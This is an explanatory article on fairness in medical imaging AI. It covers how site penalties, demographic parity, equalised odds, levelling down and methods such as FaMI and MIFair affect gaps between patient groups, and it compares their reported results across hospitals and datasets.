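Removing site information makes a model fairer to a group of patients, such as those of one sex, age range or race, if the model performed worse on that group because of where its members were scanned. Hospitals serve different mixes of these groups, so a model that does worse on one hospital's scans also tends to do worse on the groups who go there most. A site penalty only addresses differences between hospitals, and gaps between groups can have other causes.

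### Hospitals serve different patients

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2024) compares six public collections of chest X-rays. Black patients account for 15.6% of the images from Boston (MIMIC) but 5.4% of those from Stanford (CheXpert). People aged 18 or under make up 21.8% of the images from Hanoi and 3.7% of those from Alicante. Fluid around the lungs appears in 20.0% of the Boston images and 38.6% of the Stanford ones. Recognising that an image came from Stanford therefore gives a network some information about the patient's likely race and disease.

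A model's performance can also vary more with the scanner's manufacturer than with the patient's age, sex or race. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) describes a brain-scan model tested for gaps in AUC across all four. Most gaps were small, and the main exceptions were between scanner manufacturers on two types of MRI scan. Most of the scans used for pretraining came from Siemens scanners.

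### How the gap can change

Suppose again that hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans, and that 90% of A's patients and 10% of B's are ill. Group 1 makes up 80% of A's patients and 20% of B's, and group 2 makes up the rest. Both groups have the same disease rate within each hospital. Group 1 then has 740 ill patients, 720 of them at A, and group 2 has 260, 180 of them at A.

The table shows the share of ill patients that a model misses before and after a penalty removes site information. The second row uses a different pair of hospitals, described below.

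| Situation | Before: group 1 / group 2 | After: group 1 / group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model relied on the hospital and now uses the real sign | 3% / 31% | 20% / 20% |
| The sign is fainter in group 2 at both hospitals | 15% / 35% | 15% / 35% |
| The model was perfect, and a marginal penalty forces equal rates of positive predictions | 0% / 0% | 86% / 62% |

In the first row, the model called everyone at A ill and everyone at B healthy. It missed all the ill patients at B, more of whom are in group 2. The real sign works equally well for both groups, so the gap disappears when the model relies on it.

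In the second row, the hospitals have the same disease rate and mix of groups. A model trained without the penalty gains nothing from recognising the hospital, so the penalty has nothing to remove and the gap stays at 20 points.

In the third row, the scans show the disease clearly and the original model finds every case. If the marginal penalty brings the share of positive predictions to 10% at both hospitals, the model can find all 100 ill patients at B but only 100 of the 900 at A. This creates a gap of about 25 points between the hospitals, where there was none before. A conditional penalty would not have changed this model.

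### Three definitions of fairness

Three of the most common measures of fairness between groups are listed below. The first two are the same guarantees that marginal and conditional independence give between sites, applied to patient groups.

| Criterion | What is equal across groups | Independence that guarantees it |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of patients the model calls ill | Features and group are independent over all patients |
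| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and specificity | Features and group are independent among patients with the same diagnosis |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity only | Features and group are independent among ill patients |

Independence between a model's features and the group is sufficient for these criteria but not necessary, because a model can satisfy any of them at one decision threshold while its features still reveal the group.

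A site penalty makes a model's features independent of the site, but not necessarily of the patient's group. Independence from the group is guaranteed only if the group affects the features through the site alone, so that patients with the same diagnosis at the same hospital have the same distribution of features in both groups. A perfect site penalty conditioned on diagnosis then also gives equalised odds for the groups. In practice this condition fails, because networks can recognise a patient's age, sex and race from a chest X-ray.

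Developers can instead apply a penalty based directly on the patient group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of penalty on CheXpert in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, with sex as the group. They removed half of the women who had the disease from the data to widen the difference in disease rates. The table gives the best-performing method's results for fluid in the lungs (oedema) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). The last three columns show gaps between men and women, and the final one is the gap in the share of positive results that are correct.

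| Task and training | AUC | Gap in share called ill | Equalised-odds gap | Gap in correct positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Oedema, marginal | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Oedema, conditional | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Cardiomegaly, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Cardiomegaly, marginal | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Cardiomegaly, conditional | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

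Each penalty did best on the criterion it guarantees, and both reduced the equalised-odds gap but lowered AUC by 0.01. However, positive results became less comparable between men and women, so a doctor who reads every positive result in the same way would be wrong more often for one sex.

Parikh and colleagues conclude that removing group information is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. Their strongest evidence against the marginal penalty comes from non-medical tabular data. On Dutch census records, the penalty raised the equalised-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. Its effects on X-rays were milder, perhaps because disease rates differed less between the sexes. It also left some information about sex in the X-ray features, from which probes could still identify a patient's sex with an AUC of about 0.6.

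Tests can also miss information that remains after removal. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chest tubes, which are strongly linked to collapsed lung because doctors often insert them to treat it. They edited the features of frozen models so that the average was the same for patients with and without a tube. A probe tested on all patients then detected tubes less well than a guess based only on the diagnosis, but tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. An audit for information about a patient group likewise needs to test within each diagnosis.

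### Levelling down

A gap between groups can close because results improve for the worse-served group or because they decline for the better-served group, which is called levelling down. Both happen in the first row of the hospital example, where group 2's missed cases fall from 80 to 52 and group 1's rise from 20 to 148. The gap is gone, but the total number of missed cases has doubled from 100 to 200. The change may still be worthwhile if the model will be used at a hospital where the old rule would fail.

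In the worst case, a model can fully satisfy all three criteria without benefiting any patient, for example by ignoring the scan and answering at random. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which studies models that write radiology reports, warns that a uniformly weak model can appear fair. In its comparison on MIMIC X-rays, an adversarial fairness method scored 9.36 on GREEN, a measure of report quality, while the paper's proposed method scored 34.32.

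Removal does not always reduce performance this much. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) reports that adversarial training removed sex and age from the features of 3D CT scans while preserving predictions of lung cancer risk. Developers can show whether levelling down has occurred by publishing each group's error rates before and after applying the penalty, since the gap between groups is not enough to identify it.

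### FaMI: a penalty that needs only the gradient

Fairness-aware Mutual Information regularisation (FaMI) applies a mutual-information penalty directly to patient groups. Sadri, DeSilvio and Viswanath (2025), in *Mutual Information Regularization for Fairness-aware Deep Imaging Representations*, presented it at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. Its loss is

loss = prediction error + μ × I(U;V),

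where U is the patient's group, V is the network's output and μ plays the same role as λ in a site penalty. The penalty applies to the output, so earlier layers can still hold information about the group.

FaMI skips the estimate that MINE trains a second network to make, because training only needs the direction in which the mutual information falls. Sadri and colleagues get this direction from the score-function difference:

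λ(u,v) = ∇ᵥ ln p(u|v).

Here λ(u,v) is a vector computed for each patient, not a penalty weight. It is the gradient ∇ᵥ ln p(u|v), where p(u|v) is the probability that an observer who sees only the output v would assign to the patient's true group u. A small change in the output along this gradient would make the group easier to guess, so FaMI moves the output in the opposite direction. By Bayes' rule, λ(u,v) equals ∇ᵥ ln p(v|u) − ∇ᵥ ln p(v), the difference between two gradients that statisticians call scores.

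Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed outputs with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for the first group and −1 for the second. A patient with an output of 0 is equally likely to come from either group. The score-function difference at 0 is +1 for a patient from the first group and −1 for a patient from the second. The penalty therefore lowers the output of the patient from the first group and raises the output of the patient from the second, which brings the groups closer together.

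Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of patients and compute the network's output for each.
2. Estimate each patient's score-function difference from the batch, using polynomial kernels. This takes no second network.
3. Multiply it by the Jacobian, which records how the patient's output responds to each weight, and average over the batch. The result is the gradient of the penalty.
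4. Compute the gradient of the prediction error in the usual way.
5. Change the weights against the sum of the two gradients, with the penalty's gradient multiplied by μ.

In step 3, multiplying by the Jacobian has to come before averaging. At any given output, the groups' score-function differences, weighted by how likely each group is, add up to zero. Averaging first would therefore give zero, and the penalty would do nothing. The paper's gradient formula, read literally, averages first, but its algorithm uses the correct order.

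### What FaMI's tests found

Sadri and colleagues tested FaMI on two tasks. The first was to detect glaucoma from 3D scans of the retina (OCT), with patients grouped by race. It used 2,100 patients for training and 1,200 for testing, split equally between Asian, Black and White patients. The second was to predict from an MRI scan whether a rectal tumour would disappear after treatment, with patients grouped by sex. It used 130 patients for training and 56 for testing, from four institutions.

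The table gives results on the test sets, with μ at 0.5. EOM measures how balanced sensitivity is across groups, and higher is better. EOdd measures differences in sensitivity and false positives, and lower is better. DenseNet is a convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Method | Glaucoma AUC | Glaucoma EOM | Glaucoma EOdd | Rectal AUC | Rectal EOM | Rectal EOdd |
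|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.65 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.66 |
| DenseNet, outputs normalised by group (FIN) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.34 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| DenseNet with MINE | 0.72 | 0.71 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| DenseNet with FaMI | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| ViT with MINE | 0.74 | 0.72 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| ViT with MIGE | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
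| ViT with FaMI | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

FaMI improved accuracy and both fairness measures over ordinary training, so these figures show no levelling down overall. It clearly beat MINE, and its penalty fluctuated much less during training. Its lead over MIGE, another method that estimates the gradient directly, was smaller. The abstract gives the ViT version an AUC of 0.83 on glaucoma, but its AUC on the test set was 0.81, the same as FIN's.

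One weakness of this evidence is that FaMI's penalty targets one kind of fairness while its results measure another. Sadri and colleagues define a fair prediction as one that is independent of the group, which is demographic parity, but they score the models on sensitivity and false positives. If glaucoma is more common in one racial group, an accurate model that fully satisfies the penalty must have unequal error rates. Their table gives the number of patients with glaucoma and the number of patients of each race, but not how many of each race have glaucoma. The improvement in EOdd is therefore an experimental finding that the theory does not predict.

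The EOdd values are also hard to interpret. If the measure adds the gap in sensitivity to the gap in false-positive rate, its maximum for two sexes is 2. The ordinary network's 1.66 on rectal cancer would then mean that it classed nearly all patients of one sex as responders and almost none of the other. Studies of retinal scans from the same Harvard source report far smaller gaps. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2026) reports equalised-odds gaps of 7 to 8 percentage points between races with three existing penalties. *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports gaps between races of 3 points in sensitivity and 16 in false-positive rate for an ordinary model. FaMI's EOdd probably has a different scale, so it can be used to rank the methods but doesn't show how unequal the errors are.

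The second problem is that the rectal test set is small. Only 11 of its 56 patients responded to treatment, and 22 were women. If women responded as often as men, about four of the responders were women, and missing one more of them would lower sensitivity for women by about 25 percentage points. The AUC of 0.81 is uncertain by about 0.16 either way, so the range includes the 0.69 from ordinary training. In the main results table, only training results are marked as statistically significant.

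The third problem is the convergence theorem, meant to show that training settles down. It requires a learning rate η of at least 1/(μM²), where M is an upper limit on the size of the Jacobian. Such conditions normally set a maximum, because gradient descent overshoots when its steps are too large. The last line of the proof shows that the size of the penalty's gradient is at most ημM² times itself, which forces the gradient to zero only if ημM² is below 1. The theorem's inequality therefore appears to be reversed.

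The proof also assumes that the penalty reduces the mutual information to zero. When disease rates differ between groups, reducing the prediction error conflicts with reducing the mutual information, so training with a fixed μ will generally leave some mutual information. FaMI may still work in practice, but only the experiments support it. Reviewers for the conference also asked how the results depend on μ, which Sadri and colleagues left to future work.

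### MIFair: several traits at once

FaMI's tests covered one trait at a time, which can hide unfairness to people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose a model predicts illness in 60% of each of two groups, Black women and White men, and in 40% of each of two others, Black men and White women, and all four groups are the same size. The model then predicts illness in 50% of each sex and each race. Its prediction therefore shares no information with sex alone or race alone, but it shares 0.029 bits with the two together.

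*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) penalises the mutual information between a full list of traits and a quantity chosen to match the fairness criterion. For demographic parity, that quantity is the prediction. For equal opportunity, it is the prediction among people whose true label is positive. For equal accuracy, it is whether the prediction is correct. The method estimates the mutual information by counting how often each combination of traits and prediction occurs in a batch, using the model's probabilities in place of yes-or-no answers.

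The main test used US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex, race and relationship status, with two values each, gave eight groups. With a strong enough penalty, the gaps between all pairs of groups fell within 0.2, a common rule of thumb for an acceptable difference. In a separate test with 20 groups, the penalty cut the mutual information from 0.028 to 0.0045, but accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.8%. Penalising differences in accuracy widened the gaps in equal opportunity.

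Monnier and colleagues also tested MIFair on photographs of celebrities' faces, but not on medical images, where small groups would be a bigger problem. The census experiment put all 33,916 training records in a single batch, which isn't feasible for scans. Black women account for 2.6% of CheXpert's images, so about one random batch of 64 in five would contain none. On average, a batch would include fewer than one image of a Black woman with fluid around the lungs, leaving almost no data for calculating an equal opportunity penalty. Even in the census data, equal opportunity was the hardest of the three criteria to improve, because only a quarter of the records had a positive label.

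### Does fairness carry over to another hospital?

Yang and colleagues published the first large-scale study of this question in 2024. They trained 3,456 models on Boston's X-rays, covering four diagnoses, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, then tested them on the other five collections. They measured fairness as the gap between patient groups in how often a model missed disease. For the label "no finding", a miss meant wrongly declaring an ill patient healthy.

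In Boston, several methods, including gradient reversal against the patient group, reduced the gaps with little loss of AUC. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC on the other collections, but models with smaller gaps in Boston did not consistently have smaller gaps elsewhere. The correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs when patients were grouped by age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung when they were grouped by sex and race combined. It was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and group, and weakly positive in another 3.

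A model can become less fair at a new hospital if its errors increase more for one group than another. A "no finding" model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

Choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston was a poor way to find one that would be fair elsewhere. Models whose features held the least information about the group had smaller gaps on average, and gradient reversal did best among the training methods. This is the most encouraging result for penalties on group information. But only one of the five outside collections, Stanford's, recorded race, so the evidence on race comes from a single pair of hospitals.

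Parikh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why fairness fails to transfer. If only the groups' disease rates change, a conditional guarantee still holds because it compares patients with the same diagnosis, but a marginal guarantee does not. They tested this on non-medical data by training models with equal rates in both groups, then evaluating them on data where the rates differed. The gap in positive predictions under the marginal penalty grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalised-odds gap under the conditional penalty stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

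*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at the two hospitals that recorded race. None showed a statistically significant difference in AUC between races within either hospital, though this doesn't prove that the AUCs are equal. Error rates differed between groups when all groups shared one decision threshold, the score above which a model calls a patient ill. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining a model.

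Thresholds also transfer badly between hospitals. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a network with thresholds tuned on NIH X-rays found 42.4% of oedema cases at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. Its AUC at Stanford was above 0.82, so it still ranked patients well. If one group of patients mostly attends the second hospital, such a failure mainly harms that group. Resetting the threshold with local diagnoses would address the problem more directly than removing site information.

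### When to keep group or site information

Sometimes a model should use the information that a penalty removes. To decide when, Jones and colleagues propose that developers imagine a setting without the suspected bias and ask whether the link between group and disease would remain. Breast cancer can look different in men and women because breast density differs, and that would be true in any hospital. A hospital's habit of underdiagnosing one group would not exist in a fair setting, so a model shouldn't learn it.

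If the difference is lasting, Jones and colleagues recommend ordinary training, or even giving the model the patient's age or sex as an extra input when the image doesn't show it clearly. They also warn that equal error rates may then be the wrong goal, because the disease may be harder to see in one group.

*Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of this kind, HyperAdapt. A small additional network reads the patient's traits and slightly adjusts the weights of the main one. In a test on 16,577 photographs of skin conditions, the only trait was skin type. Compared with ordinary training, the F1 score rose by 3.5% for lighter skin and 4.9% for darker skin, and the equalised-odds gap shrank by 9%. Both groups gained, and the worse-served group gained more, so the gap did not shrink through levelling down.

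The largest improvement came on a smaller set of 2,298 skin images, where HyperAdapt's F1 score was 0.644, versus 0.596 for ordinary training. That dataset includes up to 26 facts about each patient, such as whether the lesion hurts or bleeds, so much of the gain may come from symptoms rather than group membership.

The same approach is harder to apply to site. A patient's age means the same thing at every hospital, so a model can use it anywhere, but a hospital's code is meaningless to the model if that hospital supplied no training data. The model would need some of that hospital's scans, with diagnoses, to learn how to adjust.
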